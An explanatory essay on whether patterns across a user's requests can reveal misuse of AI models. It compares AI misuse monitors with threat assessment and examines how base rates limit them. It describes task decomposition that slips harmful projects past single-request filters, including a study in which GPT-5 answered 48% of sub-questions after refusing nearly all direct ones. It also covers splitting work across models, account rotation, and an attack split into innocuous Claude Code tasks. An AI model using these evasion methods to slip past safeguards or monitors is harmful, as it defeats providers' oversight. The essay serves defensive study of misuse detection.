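# Can patterns of conversation reveal malicious intent behind harmless-looking requests?

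## How a harmful project can be spread over harmless requests

Companies that run AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude train them to refuse plainly harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud, hacking or violence. Many also add a monitor, a separate system that reads the traffic and flags suspected misuse. These defenses work best when a single message reveals the harm. A person with a harmful project can often avoid sending such a message by asking for the pieces one at a time. Researchers and providers have therefore turned to conversation-level behavior, meaning patterns across a series of requests, such as their order, repetition, escalation, changes of topic, and the user's reaction to refusals.

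Other professions have long tried to infer intent from behavior. Threat assessors judge whether a particular person is moving toward violence, employers look for staff who abuse their access to the organization, and banks look for fraud in the pattern of a customer's payments. It is an open question how much of their experience applies to conversations with an AI model.

### Decomposition

Researchers call it decomposition when someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. The definition in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) requires that the requests together be enough to achieve the harmful goal and that no single request be enough. A filter that reads one request at a time can therefore judge every request correctly and still let the whole project through. A stricter filter does not fix this, because it would also refuse everyone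 else who asks the same ordinary questions.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes the usual procedure. The attacker, or a weak model without safeguards acting for the attacker, breaks the task into innocent-looking questions. A stronger model with safeguards answers them, and the weak model combines the answers. The researchers tested this on fifty multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models mostly refuse. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 got about 1% right because it declined nearly all of them. It answered 48% of the sub-questions, and with those answers the weak model scored 45%, compared with about 25% for guessing among four options. Splitting lowered the score on questions that the strong model would answer directly, so the method mainly suits people who expect a refusal.

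A provider that keeps a user's full history may still never see the malicious part of a project, because the user can give that part to a different model. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) used a leading model for the hard but harmless parts of a task and a weaker, unrestricted model for the easy but malicious parts. The combination produced hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone, although the leading model never wrote anything malicious.

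### The fraudulent job applicant

A man who wants a remote job under a false identity might first ask for a cover letter for a programming job. Later he asks for good answers to common interview questions. Once he has an offer, he asks for help setting up a company laptop so that he can work on it from somewhere else. Honest applicants and employees make the same requests, and he never mentions that the name on the letter is made up.

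OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has described real campaigns of this kind. In February 2025 it reported banning dozens of accounts whose activity resembled a North Korean scheme to place IT workers in Western companies and collect their pay for the regime. According to OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), the accounts produced résumés and cover letters tailored to particular vacancies, invented referees, and generated answers during interviews. After apparently getting hired, the users asked for help doing the job and for excuses to explain why they avoided video calls or worked odd hours. OpenAI's second case study under that title, from June 2025, added questions about remote-work set-ups and distinguished core operators from contractors who seemed to fill in applications for them. The operators also asked for help recruiting Americans to run what Axios' *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts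 linked to North Korean IT worker fraud* (2025) calls laptop farms, where company-issued computers are kept while somebody abroad does the work. The scheme has continued since, and the OECD's *North Korean IT Workers Use AI for Fraudulent Remote Employment* (2026), an August 2026 entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that 39 people have been arrested or charged.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues use this case to argue that detection from single prompts is impossible. That seems too strong, because a request for a cover story to explain never appearing on video is peculiar on its own. Microsoft and Google had also already published the scheme's habits, so OpenAI's investigators knew roughly what to look for. The case shows that a provider can recognize a known operation across many requests, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have worked out a new one from the cover letters.

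The same difficulty arises with violence. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a truck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, causing minor injuries to seven people. Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025) reports that he had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The local sheriff, quoted by MPR News (2025), said he knew of no earlier case on US soil of someone using ChatGPT to help build such a device. Investigators reviewed the questions after the explosion, when they already knew what he had done.

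### What a provider can examine

The smallest unit that can be checked for malicious intent is a single request. This check requires no memory of earlier requests and no knowledge of who is asking, and it catches people who state their purpose. For example, under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife but refuse if the user says he wants to kill his sister with it.

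A conversation also shows how requests follow one another. After a user voices harmful intent, the constitution allows Claude to stay wary for the rest of the exchange, even if the user says he was joking. Someone who rewords a refused question four times also provides evidence that no single wording contains. The model can find both signals in the transcript, which it already needs in order to reply. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) applies the same idea to users in distress, where risk may emerge gradually from subtle cues. The sequence of messages also shows when a project turns harmful. In one example from Pramod and colleagues, an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) drafts a password-stealing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails out the stolen data at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would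 be premature, and by message 71 the data would already be gone. However, a user can easily open a new chat, where the model no longer has the evidence from the old one.

An account can link conversations over days or months, showing that the cover letter, the interview answers and the laptop questions came from one user. This works only if the company has stored the history and can attach it to a stable identity, and neither is guaranteed. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, keeps prompts for up to 30 days to detect abuse, according to an answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025), but keeps none for customers it has approved for modified monitoring. Its system classifies the content of prompts and separately looks for patterns in a customer's usage, which Microsoft says include how often harmful content appears and how severe it is. It also computes an abuse score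 from 0 to 1 for individual users, but it identifies them by an ID that the customer sends.

OpenAI faces the same gap when another company's app stands between it and the user. According to *Safety checks*, its guide for developers, OpenAI counts repeated high-risk requests by organization, sends a warning, and cuts off access to the model if they continue past a deadline, usually seven days. It can single out one end user only if the app sends a stable identifier, which OpenAI recommends but does not require. For products that people use without logging in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* accepts a session ID instead, which may cover little more than one conversation. OpenAI also asks developers to keep blocked users from opening new accounts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues concede that a determined attacker could rotate accounts, but say that each new one takes some effort and may need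 a new payment method.

Providers can counter account rotation by looking at groups of accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty targets. Software outside Claude divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and Anthropic later pieced the campaign together from separate sessions. A provider can't do this by tracking a single login, so it needs another way to link accounts, such as similar content. The paper's monitor converts each exchange into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups exchanges whose numbers are close together.

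The links between requests can be very faint. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) considers attackers who copy a model by collecting its answers through many accounts. Each account sends about as many queries as a typical user, so only the relationships between accounts could reveal the attack. If 50 of a provider's 100,000 accounts were involved, the provider would have to compare traffic across all 100,000 to look for them.

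### Three inferences behind "revealing intent"

When people say that a pattern of requests reveals intent, they may mean that the requests belong to one project, that the project is harmful, or that this person means to carry it out. These claims need different evidence. In the job-applicant case, the requests belong to one project if the same invented programmer appears in the résumé and the interview answers. The project is harmful because he and his referees do not exist and a real employer is meant to pay him. It is harder to establish what each participant intended. Some of the recruiting posts seemed designed to attract Americans who would support the scheme without knowing it, and a contractor paid to fill in application forms may know a lot or very little about the rest of the scheme.

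Pramod and colleagues call the harmful goal h an "intent", but they define it as something the requests jointly achieve, regardless of who typed them. A safety tester who sends the same requests as a criminal meets this definition equally well.

Suppose an account asks over one week how employers check the identity of remote staff, then requests a résumé for an invented programmer in Ohio, his answers for a job interview, and finally reasons he might give for never turning on his camera. The requests clearly belong together, but at least four kinds of people could have sent them.

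| Who is asking | Why | Further behavior that would point to them |
|---|---|---|
| Novelist | A character lives by this fraud | Asks for scenes, motives and consequences; reworks the prose; has no need of a real vacancy |
| Researcher | Is preparing a course for recruiters | Asks for warning signs and countermeasures; wants several contrasting examples |
| Worried relative | Found similar papers on a brother's desk | Asks how to tell whether they are fake, what the law says and whom to call |
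| Offender | Wants the salary | Pastes in a live job advertisement; wants text ready to send; returns with the recruiter's reply; starts again under another name |

A single request may show no sign of malicious intent. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, pairs the same question with an innocent and a malicious backstory. OpenAI's instructions for grading intent, in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), allow for such cases with a middle level between definitely benign and definitely malicious. Their example is a user who wants code to get back into his own account, where the same code would also open other people's accounts.

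Asking for a reason helps only a little, because anyone can claim to be a novelist. Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify what users say about themselves, that some will use fiction as a shield, and that a question about the tactics of child predators could come from a predator or from a worried parent. The behavior in the last row of the table is better evidence because the offender eventually has to deal with a real employer to carry out the fraud. However, he can take that part to another model or write it himself, and a conscientious novelist might paste in a real advertisement. Further behavior changes how likely each of the four is, but doesn't settle which one it is.

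Anthropic has a method for handling this uncertainty in the narrower problem of what Claude should answer. Claude should imagine the same message coming from 1,000 different users and choose the response that works best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that it should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. This is a sensible policy for answering, and it doesn't require judging the person who asked. Flagging an account is different because it encourages a conclusion about one particular user.

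### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a monitor checks 100 fraudulent accounts and 1,000 innocent ones, and flags 80 of the fraudulent accounts and 50 of the innocent ones. Its recall, the share of real cases it flags, is 80%, and its false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases it flags, is 5%. Lowering the threshold for a flag normally raises both numbers, so recall means little without the false-positive rate. Pramod and colleagues report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%, because they argue that a provider can tolerate stopping or reviewing only a small part of its harmless traffic.

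A third measure, the AUC, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.60 for one widely used filter when it judged the pieces of split-up tasks one by one.

Such figures depend on the unit researchers count. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues treat a whole campaign as caught once the monitor blocks any one of its harmful requests, but they count false positives by conversation. Reaching 80% recall by that standard is much easier than blocking 80% of the harmful requests. None of the three measures depends on how common misuse is, so a provider can't learn from them what share of its flagged accounts are real cases.

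People disagree about what a provider should do with these patterns. Some would examine behavior over time because they believe persistence, escalation and preparation reveal a purpose that is hidden in single requests. Skeptics reply that planned harm is so rare that even a good detector would mostly flag innocent people. Others would track operations rather than judge individuals, looking for the shared methods and linked accounts that a working scheme leaves behind. Privacy critics argue that whatever misuse this uncovered would not justify storing and searching everyone's conversations.

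## The case for reading behavior over time

More than most other professions, behavioral threat assessors have developed the idea that conduct reveals intent. They assess the risk of violence and try to manage it. They argue that a planned attack takes preparation, often over weeks or months, and that people who know what to look for can notice the preparation in time. The US Secret Service pioneered the practice, and the field still relies on a study the agency ran in the 1990s.

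### Making a threat and posing one

*Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1998) describes a study of all 83 people known to have attacked a prominent public figure in the United States, or to have come close, between 1949 and 1996. The researchers collected court, mental health and other records on each person and interviewed 24 of them. None of the 43 who actually attacked had sent the target a direct threat beforehand, though many people assume that would-be assassins announce themselves. Fewer than one in ten of the 83 had communicated a direct threat against the target to either the target or the police.

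Fein and Vossekuil therefore distinguish making a threat from posing one. A person makes a threat by saying he will do harm, and poses one by behaving as if he is working toward it. Most people who make threats never pose one, and those who pose one often say nothing about it, at least to the target. In the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Protecting Judicial Officials* (2006), Frederick Calhoun and Stephen Weston call people who attack without threatening "hunters" and people who threaten without attacking "howlers".

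A filter that checks one message at a time is good at catching open threats, such as a user telling a chatbot that he wants to kill his boss, though he may simply have had a bad day. It can miss a user who never says such a thing but spends three weeks asking about his boss's working hours, the building's entrances and the response time of the local police, even though those questions together may point to a danger.

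The attackers were between 16 and 73 years old, almost half had attended college, and few had been in trouble for violent crime, so Fein and Vossekuil concluded that there is no profile of an assassin. The attackers were more alike in what they did. An attacker has to choose a target, find out where that person will be, get a weapon, look at the security and decide whether to escape. Most attackers did several of these things, though not every attacker did all of them. Some kept up a normal appearance throughout. The threat assessors' main argument is that even a person who hides his motive has to do at least some of this work to carry out a plan.

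The study included only people who had attacked or come close, so it can't show how many harmless people behaved in similar ways. Fein and Vossekuil acknowledge that the overwhelming majority of cases that reach the police do not end in an attack.

### The pathway to violence

In 2003 Calhoun and Weston arranged this kind of behavior into a sequence they called the path to intended violence. It begins with a grievance, the reason that drives someone to act. For example, a man might lose custody of his children and blame the judge. Many people leave court feeling the same way, but almost none of them act on it.

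The second stage is ideation, when he settles on the idea that violence is justified and necessary. Passing thoughts of violence are common. The Texas School Safety Center's *How Threat Assessment Works*, which presents a shorter version of the pathway for schools, notes that most people who have such thoughts never act on them. A school that learns of such thoughts should look more closely, but it doesn't yet know that there is a danger.

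Research and planning come next. The man works out how he could do it, which may mean learning the judge's routine or reading about earlier attacks. During preparation, he gets a weapon and whatever else he needs, and he may practice getting into places where he shouldn't be. Breach means getting past the judge's security, which might be a courthouse checkpoint or a garden gate at home, and the attack follows.

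People do not always go through these stages one at a time and in order. Viñas-Racionero (2018), in *A Multifactorial Model of Threat Assessment Activity Applied to Educational Settings*, points out that Calhoun and Weston never claimed that everyone does, and cites a study of people who approached the British royal family in which those who attempted an attack had not followed a set path. A person can also move from the idea to the act very quickly. A monitor that required the stages to appear in order would therefore miss some of the people it was built to detect.

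The model is still useful because it puts ordinary acts in context. Looking up a courthouse's opening hours means nothing on its own, but it is more significant after a month of angry messages about one of its judges. Specialists in insider threats (harm to an organization by someone with authorized access) use a comparable model called the critical path.

### Eight warning behaviors

The pathway describes how far someone has come, but it is less helpful for judging whether he is speeding up, which an assessor with many open cases needs to know. Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues (2012) proposed eight warning behaviors for this purpose, changes in conduct that they treat as evidence of rising risk. The definitions below follow Deisinger's *Summary of Proximal & Distal Warning Behaviors* (2021). The examples come from *The Warning Behaviors of Anders Breivik* (Meloy, Habermeyer and Guldimann,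 2015), which applied the list to the man who killed 77 people in Norway on July 22, 2011, and found six of the eight behaviors.

| Warning behavior | Definition | Breivik |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Any part of researching, planning, preparing or carrying out an attack | Founded a company as cover for buying bomb materials |
| Fixation | An increasingly pathological preoccupation with a person or cause, usually with a decline in social life or work | Lectured his mother constantly about politics and saw little of his friends |
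| Identification | A wish to be a warrior or "pseudo-commando", a close association with weapons, or identification with earlier attackers or a cause | Posed in uniforms he had designed and copied passages from the Unabomber's manifesto |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, apparently unrelated to the planned attack, which may test whether he is capable of it | Absent |
| Energy burst | A rise in the frequency or variety of activities related to the target, even fairly innocuous ones, usually in the days or weeks before | Worked faster as the date approached |
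| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to harm the target | Posted his manifesto online hours before the shooting |
| Last resort | Growing desperation or distress, until violence seems the only option left | Wrote that the time for dialogue had passed |
| Directly communicated threat | A threat to the target or the police beforehand | Absent |

Breivik's preparations are one of the closest parallels in physical violence to decomposition, the splitting of a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. He set up a farming company in 2009 so that he would have a plausible reason to buy what he needed. He later rented a real farm, whose identification number allowed him to order fertilizer in bulk. He had joined a pistol club years earlier to improve his chances of buying a pistol legally. He would have looked like a farmer to a supplier and a shooting enthusiast to the club. Meloy and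 colleagues, who analyzed the case knowing its outcome, say that it would have been extremely difficult to pick Breivik out beforehand from the other terrorist threats in Norway.

Leakage has attracted the most attention of the eight because it often starts an investigation. In *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment*, Meloy and O'Toole (2011) count letters, diaries, emails and online posts as well as conversation, and they include unintentional disclosures. In one sample of 30 adult mass murderers, 67% had leaked their intent. In a Secret Service study of 37 school attacks, at least one other person had known of the attacker's thoughts or plans in 81% of cases. None of the studies had a control group, and Meloy and O'Toole call the results only suggestive.

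One of their cases shows both the promise of leakage and the trouble with it. Five months before Charles Whitman shot people from the clock tower of the University of Texas in 1966, he told a university psychiatrist that he had fantasized about going up there with a deer rifle. The psychiatrist did nothing, and explained afterward that other students often made similar references to violence.

Telling a chatbot about a planned attack would probably count as leakage under Meloy and O'Toole's definition. They count a diary as leakage if someone could have discovered it before the attack. A user may think of a chat log as private, like a diary, but a company stores it and may be able to read it the same day.

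### Energy burst and harmless requests

Energy burst is the warning behavior that most closely resembles the problem of harm spread over harmless requests. An assessor looks for an increase in the number or variety of a person's activities related to the target, whether or not any single act is sinister.

Suppose the man who lost his custody case used to mention the judge to a chatbot about once a month. Now, in a single week, he asks where to park near the courthouse, when a charity dinner where she is speaking will end, whether the hotel has a side entrance, and what the weather will be that evening. A model should answer all of these questions. The warning sign is the number and variety of questions that concern one person.

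To detect this, a monitor would have to recognize that the four questions share a target, although only one mentions her. It would also need to know what is normal for this user. Meloy and colleagues admit that energy burst is difficult to identify without knowing a good deal about how active the person usually is. An AI company may know this better than a threat assessor, who has to reconstruct someone's habits from interviews and records. If someone has used an account daily for a year, the company has a time-stamped record of what he usually asks about. It has no such record for a new account, or for an old one whose owner talks to several chatbots.

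An energy burst may have an ordinary explanation. Meloy and colleagues suggest that attackers often just underestimate how much they have left to do and have to hurry before the date they have set. The same thing happens to people organizing weddings or finishing a thesis, and a novelist with a deadline could produce a week of questions very like the ones about the judge. A rise in activity is therefore a poor reason to start worrying about someone, though it may be a good reason to worry more about someone already of concern. The available test fits this reading. *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026) found energy burst among the three strongest predictors of violence, but everyone in the sample had already made a threat, and the nonviolent people showed warning behaviors too.

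The match with decomposition is also incomplete, because an energy burst involves acceleration, while decomposition only requires that the pieces fit together. A patient person could ask one question a week for a year and never produce a burst. The two ideas share the principle that innocuous acts can count as evidence when someone reads them together.

### Judgment instead of a score

Threat assessors generally interpret the eight warning behaviors and the pathway using structured professional judgment. A trained assessor works through a fixed list of indicators but decides what each one means in the case at hand, rather than adding up points and acting on anyone who reaches a set score.

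The structure is meant to correct the older habit of unstructured judgment, which Meloy and O'Toole describe as a method in which the assessor is right because he is the assessor. They cite research showing that it is unreliable. A fixed list makes two assessors more likely to consider the same evidence. Assessors still decide whether someone poses a threat by judging the evidence as a whole, and they should also give an opinion on who the target is and how likely, severe and imminent the harm would be.

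Leaving the judgment to a person makes sense because the same act can mean very different things. Buying a rifle is unremarkable for someone who hunts every autumn. *US Violent Extremist Mobilization Indicators* (2025), a booklet from the National Counterterrorism Center, the FBI and DHS, lists 42 signs that someone may be preparing for extremist violence. Many contain the word "unusual", because the agencies are looking for departures from the individual's own normal behavior. The signs also differ in urgency, which a simple count would miss. Praising earlier attackers belongs to the booklet's motivation stage and doesn't necessarily mean an attack is coming, while releasing a farewell video suggests that one may be hours or days away. The booklet adds that some of the behavior is lawful or constitutionally protected, and that no one should open an investigation based on such behavior alone.

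Threat assessors also gather a lot of information before they decide. *A Directory of Threat Assessment Models*, by Seaward, Marchment and Gill, describes 27 programs in schools, workplaces, police forces and elsewhere. The usual advice is to form a team from several professions, such as policing, mental health and law. The team first separates the many cases of low concern from the few that might be serious. It may then consult police and medical records, and some teams interview the person being assessed, the target, relatives and colleagues. Many teams state a level of concern rather than a level of risk, because their information is incomplete and the situation keeps changing. Calhoun and Weston go further and say that managing threats well does not imply an ability to predict violence.

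This should make AI companies cautious about borrowing the indicators without the rest of the method. Microsoft's abuse score may be useful for deciding whose traffic a person should look at first, but it is not a threat assessment. A language model could do more than add up points, since it can go through a list of indicators and explain why each does or doesn't seem to apply, but it can't interview the user's family.

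A threat assessment starts when a threat or some worrying behavior comes to a team's attention, often because somebody reported it, whereas a monitor that reads all of a company's traffic starts with millions of people nobody has complained about.

### From the pathway to a chat log

Calhoun and Weston developed their pathway to describe physical attacks, so applying it to conversations with an AI model takes some guesswork. The man with the custody case might leave traces like these.

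| Stage | What the log could show | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance | The same complaint about the judge, returning in ever angrier terms | The hearing itself, the lost job, the divorce, unless he brings them up |
| Ideation | Claims that violence would be justified; attempts to get the model to agree | Whether he tells his family the same thing or only lets off steam online |
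| Research and planning | Interest in earlier attackers; questions that narrow from courthouses in general to one building and one date | Visits to the building; research done elsewhere |
| Preparation | Requests for a timetable, or for help with particular equipment | Purchases, weapons training, money changing hands |
| Breach | Questions about getting past a specific guard or door | The journey there and the approach |

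Grievance and fixation should be among the easier signs to detect, because people express them in words and do so repeatedly, and a computer can measure repetition. A man who has stopped seeing his friends may still type to a chatbot every night. But lonely and angry people do this too, and so do people who need help with paperwork during a lawsuit.

The shift from general to specific questions looks more promising. According to the Texas School Safety Center, people planning an attack may begin to mention times, places, targets and methods. Someone who asks how courthouses screen visitors could be writing a thriller. If he then asks which door of a particular courthouse is unguarded on Thursdays, fewer innocent explanations remain, although a nervous witness might ask that too.

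Persistence after refusal has no clear place in the pathway. The closest match is that people who run into barriers may adjust their plans to get around them, but a model's refusal is a different barrier from the judge's security. Users also reword questions because they think the model misunderstood them, and they are often right. Rewording alone is therefore weak evidence of intent. It is stronger evidence if the user gives a new reason each time, such as claiming to be a novelist on Monday and a security consultant on Wednesday.

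The largest gap is offline behavior. For each of its 42 signs, the booklet by NCTC, FBI and DHS names the people outside law enforcement who are most likely to notice it. It lists family members and peers for 41 signs and the commercial sector for 36. A chatbot company may be able to notice fewer than 36, because the commercial sector includes shop assistants and travel agents as well as online service providers. Shop assistants and travel agents are the ones likely to notice an odd purchase of body armor or a one-way ticket. The booklet does not list the commercial sector for signs such as strange goodbyes, withdrawal from family, and a sudden change in how someone talks.

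Many of the more general warning signs in *Pathway to Violence* (2025), a fact sheet from CISA, the US agency for infrastructure security, also happen offline. They include drug and alcohol abuse, worse performance at work, lost interest in hobbies, and upheaval at home. These appear in a chat only if the user mentions them. They matter to assessors because more than half of the people in Fein and Vossekuil's study had gone through a major stressful event in the year before they acted. Fein and Vossekuil also want investigators to find out whether the people around a suspect encourage violence or tell him that it is unacceptable, but a chat log contains at most the suspect's own account of this.

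A provider therefore holds only part of the evidence. That part could be important, particularly when a user confides in nobody else, and OpenAI has begun to use signals from across a user's conversations. But threat assessors would normally treat this evidence as a reason to look for the rest.

### Misuse without a grievance

The comparison with threat assessment is weakest when anger isn't the motive. Threat assessors built their models around violence against a target, while much of the misuse that worries AI companies is fraud, hacking or influence work, which people do for money or because someone told them to. The North Korean workers who apply for remote jobs under false names have no quarrel with the companies that hire them. Fein and Vossekuil found money among the motives of assassins in only a few cases.

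Many of the warning behaviors don't apply to someone without a grievance. Fixation, identification and last resort describe states of mind that are unlikely in a salaried fraudster, and novel aggression requires violence. Leakage may also be rarer. Many of the attackers in the Secret Service study craved attention, which may help explain why so many of them talked, but someone who lives off a fraud has good reason to keep quiet and no particular wish to be famous. A monitor trained to look for these signs could miss a professional criminal and flag a customer who is furious with his landlord.

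The role of the target differs too. An attacker's questions tend to close in on one person or place, and Viñas-Racionero observes that most stages of the pathway implicitly measure the attacker's progress toward getting physically close to the victim. A fraudulent job applicant can use any employer that will hire him. If one turns him down, he sends the same cover letter to the next, so his requests increase in number without becoming more focused.

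Energy burst is a weaker sign of fraud for a related reason. Breivik was working toward a single day, so his activity could build up to it. Fraud is more like ongoing work, so an account may be busy from its first day and stay busy for months, with no quieter period to compare it with. The work may also be divided among several people, including contractors who know little about its purpose, and a model of how one person reaches a decision doesn't fit a team well.

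Hacking fits better. A hacker studies a network, obtains tools and gets past its defenses, so research, preparation and breach carry over almost literally, even though the two earlier stages may be missing. A defender of the threat assessors' approach could argue from this that grievance was never essential to it, and that it depends instead on plans requiring preparation and preparation leaving traces, which is as true of fraud as of murder.

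That seems right, and someone could write a pathway for employment fraud: invent a worker, apply, pass the interview, receive the laptop, and keep up the pretense. But they would have to base it on schemes that investigators had already uncovered, and they would need a separate pathway for romance scams. Each pathway would describe the steps of the fraud, regardless of who commits it or how they feel about the victim.

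## The case that rare events defeat prediction

Even if attackers' preparations leave some traces in chat logs, a skeptic can doubt that a monitor could find the attackers, because people who plan serious violence are a tiny share of any large population. Every detector wrongly flags some innocent people, and even one that catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else can flag far more innocent people than attackers. Most flags will therefore fall on innocent people, who will take up most of the investigators' time. Skeptics of counterterrorism programs add that a much better detector is unlikely, because attacks are too few and too varied to teach a computer what to look for.

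This argument is older than chatbots. Computer-security researchers developed it for network alarms, and critics of US government data programs adopted it after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

### What a flag is worth

The positive predictive value of a monitor is the share of its flags that are real cases. It follows from Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. If someone picks an account at random, the chance that it is a real case and the monitor flags it is b × r. The chance that it is innocent and the monitor flags it anyway is (1 − b) × f. Every flag arises in one of these two ways, so

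positive predictive value = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The monitor described earlier flagged 80 of 100 fraudulent accounts and 50 of 1,000 innocent ones, so 80 of its 130 flags were correct, a positive predictive value of 62%. That value depends on fraud being common, at one account in eleven. If only one account in 10,000 were fraudulent, about one in 600 of the monitor's flags would be correct.

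People tend to forget the base rate when they judge such cases by intuition, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied this to computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His example is a small office network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day each leave a trace in ten records, so 20 records in a million are evidence of an attack. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the office would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

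Axelsson worried that the people who answer a detector's alarms would stop believing them. He took studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills to suggest that most people do so well before half of a device's alarms are false. When he compared his requirement with published tests, several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. Some detectors that looked for known attacks came close, though in the largest test recall fell sharply on new kinds of attack. He did not claim that the standard was unreachable, and wrote that proving this would take as much work as reaching it.

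### Nine hundred million users

According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. Everything else in the following example is hypothetical.

Suppose that one in a million of a service's 900 million users is planning serious violence, or 900 people. A monitor with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 891 of them, along with about 9 million innocent people, so roughly one flag in 10,000 would be real. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flagged account and worked 40 hours a week would come across a real case about once every ten months.

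For half of the flags to be real, the monitor could flag no more than 891 innocent people out of 900 million, a false-positive rate of about one in a million. Better recall would hardly matter, since catching all 900 would add just nine true flags.

The base rate here is a guess, but even if a hundred times as many people were planning violence, only about 1% of the flags would be real. The example also assumes a low false-positive rate. The benchmark for misuse monitors by Pramod and colleagues, discussed earlier, allows a rate of up to 10%, at which 90 million innocent people would be flagged in this example.

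A flagged user would still be about 99 times as likely to be planning violence as a user picked at random. That might help someone decide whom to look at first, but it would be a very bad reason to treat the user as an attacker.

The figure of 99 is the monitor's likelihood ratio, its recall divided by its false-positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged case is real are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, uses this form of the rule to examine the tools that help American judges decide whom to detain before trial. For a flag to be right at least half the time, the ratio must be at least (1 − b) / b, where b is the base rate. If 3% of released defendants are later arrested for a violent felony, the required ratio is about 32, while existing tools have ratios of roughly 2 to 6. The ChatGPT example requires a ratio of 999,999.

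AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a good AUC can hide the problem. Pollanen estimates that if a tool had an AUC of 0.70, its flags would be right about 70% of the time when half of the people it assesses are real cases, but only about 10% of the time when 3% are. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, since it leaves everyone in the same order. It is more useful to report the positive predictive value at several assumed base rates. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service that screens text for harm, does this for rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, though even the lowest of these is 10,000 times the rate in the earlier example.

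### Too few attacks to learn from

Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argue that nobody can build a better detector to lower the false-positive rate for terrorism. Banks train their fraud models on many thousands of known frauds a year, but major terrorist attacks happen only once or twice every few years, and each is planned and carried out differently, so there is no pattern to learn. Flagging unusual behavior instead is also unreliable, because everyone is unusual in some respect and a terrorist can take care to act normally.

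They then compare the consequences of mistakes in marketing and counterterrorism. A retailer can tolerate a mailing list that is wrong more than 90% of the time, because each mistake wastes about a dollar and a moment of somebody's attention. A 99% accurate counterterrorism system would flag about 3 million of the 300 million people then living in the United States, and each investigation of an innocent person would take time away from a genuine lead.

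Jonas and Harper's main example is a search that Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint, ran in the days after September 11. He searched records for people who matched his idea of a terrorist, using ethnicity and religion among the criteria, and listed the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats. Five of them were among the hijackers. Jonas and Harper consider the search a failure because more than 99% of the names were wrong.

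The list still did very well as a ranking. Five hijackers in 1,200 people is more than 60,000 times their share of the population, and the FBI could have looked into 1,200 people. They also object, more seriously, that Asher ran the search after the attack, when the attackers' identities and methods were known, so his list doesn't show that anyone could have drawn it up in August 2001.

Taipale (2007) answered this argument in his testimony to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*. He argued that investigators can learn patterns from the lesser acts that come before an attack, because these are much more common than attacks. They include identity theft, buying weapons, setting up front companies and watching targets. Experts can also work out likely plans from terrorists' training material.

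This is a reasonable reply, but it changes what the detector finds. Most identity thieves are not terrorists, so a model trained on identity theft will mainly catch identity thieves. That may be worth doing for its own sake. Finding the few who are planning an attack still means combining several weak signs, and their rarity again leads to many false alarms. An AI company would also struggle to find training examples, since few people who went on to commit an attack are likely to have left it a long chat history. It could invent examples, but a monitor trained on them would reflect its staff's ideas about attackers.

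### When a longer history makes things worse

Pollanen's *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows how a system that combines many signs can still flag innocent people. People who favor reading behavior over time may hope that, although anyone might ask about a courthouse, few harmless users would match fifteen separate indicators. Suppose a system checks 1,000 indicators and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each. The chance of matching fifteen indicators chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But if any fifteen will do, the system will flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million, because the average person matches five by accident and a few match many more.

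The number of innocent people flagged grows quickly as data accumulates. By the same formula, a system that checked 2,000 such indicators and still flagged anyone with fifteen matches would flag more than 80,000 innocent people in that city. A monitor that stores years of conversations and never adjusts its threshold could also flag more innocent people over time, and the most loyal customers would have the most accidental matches.

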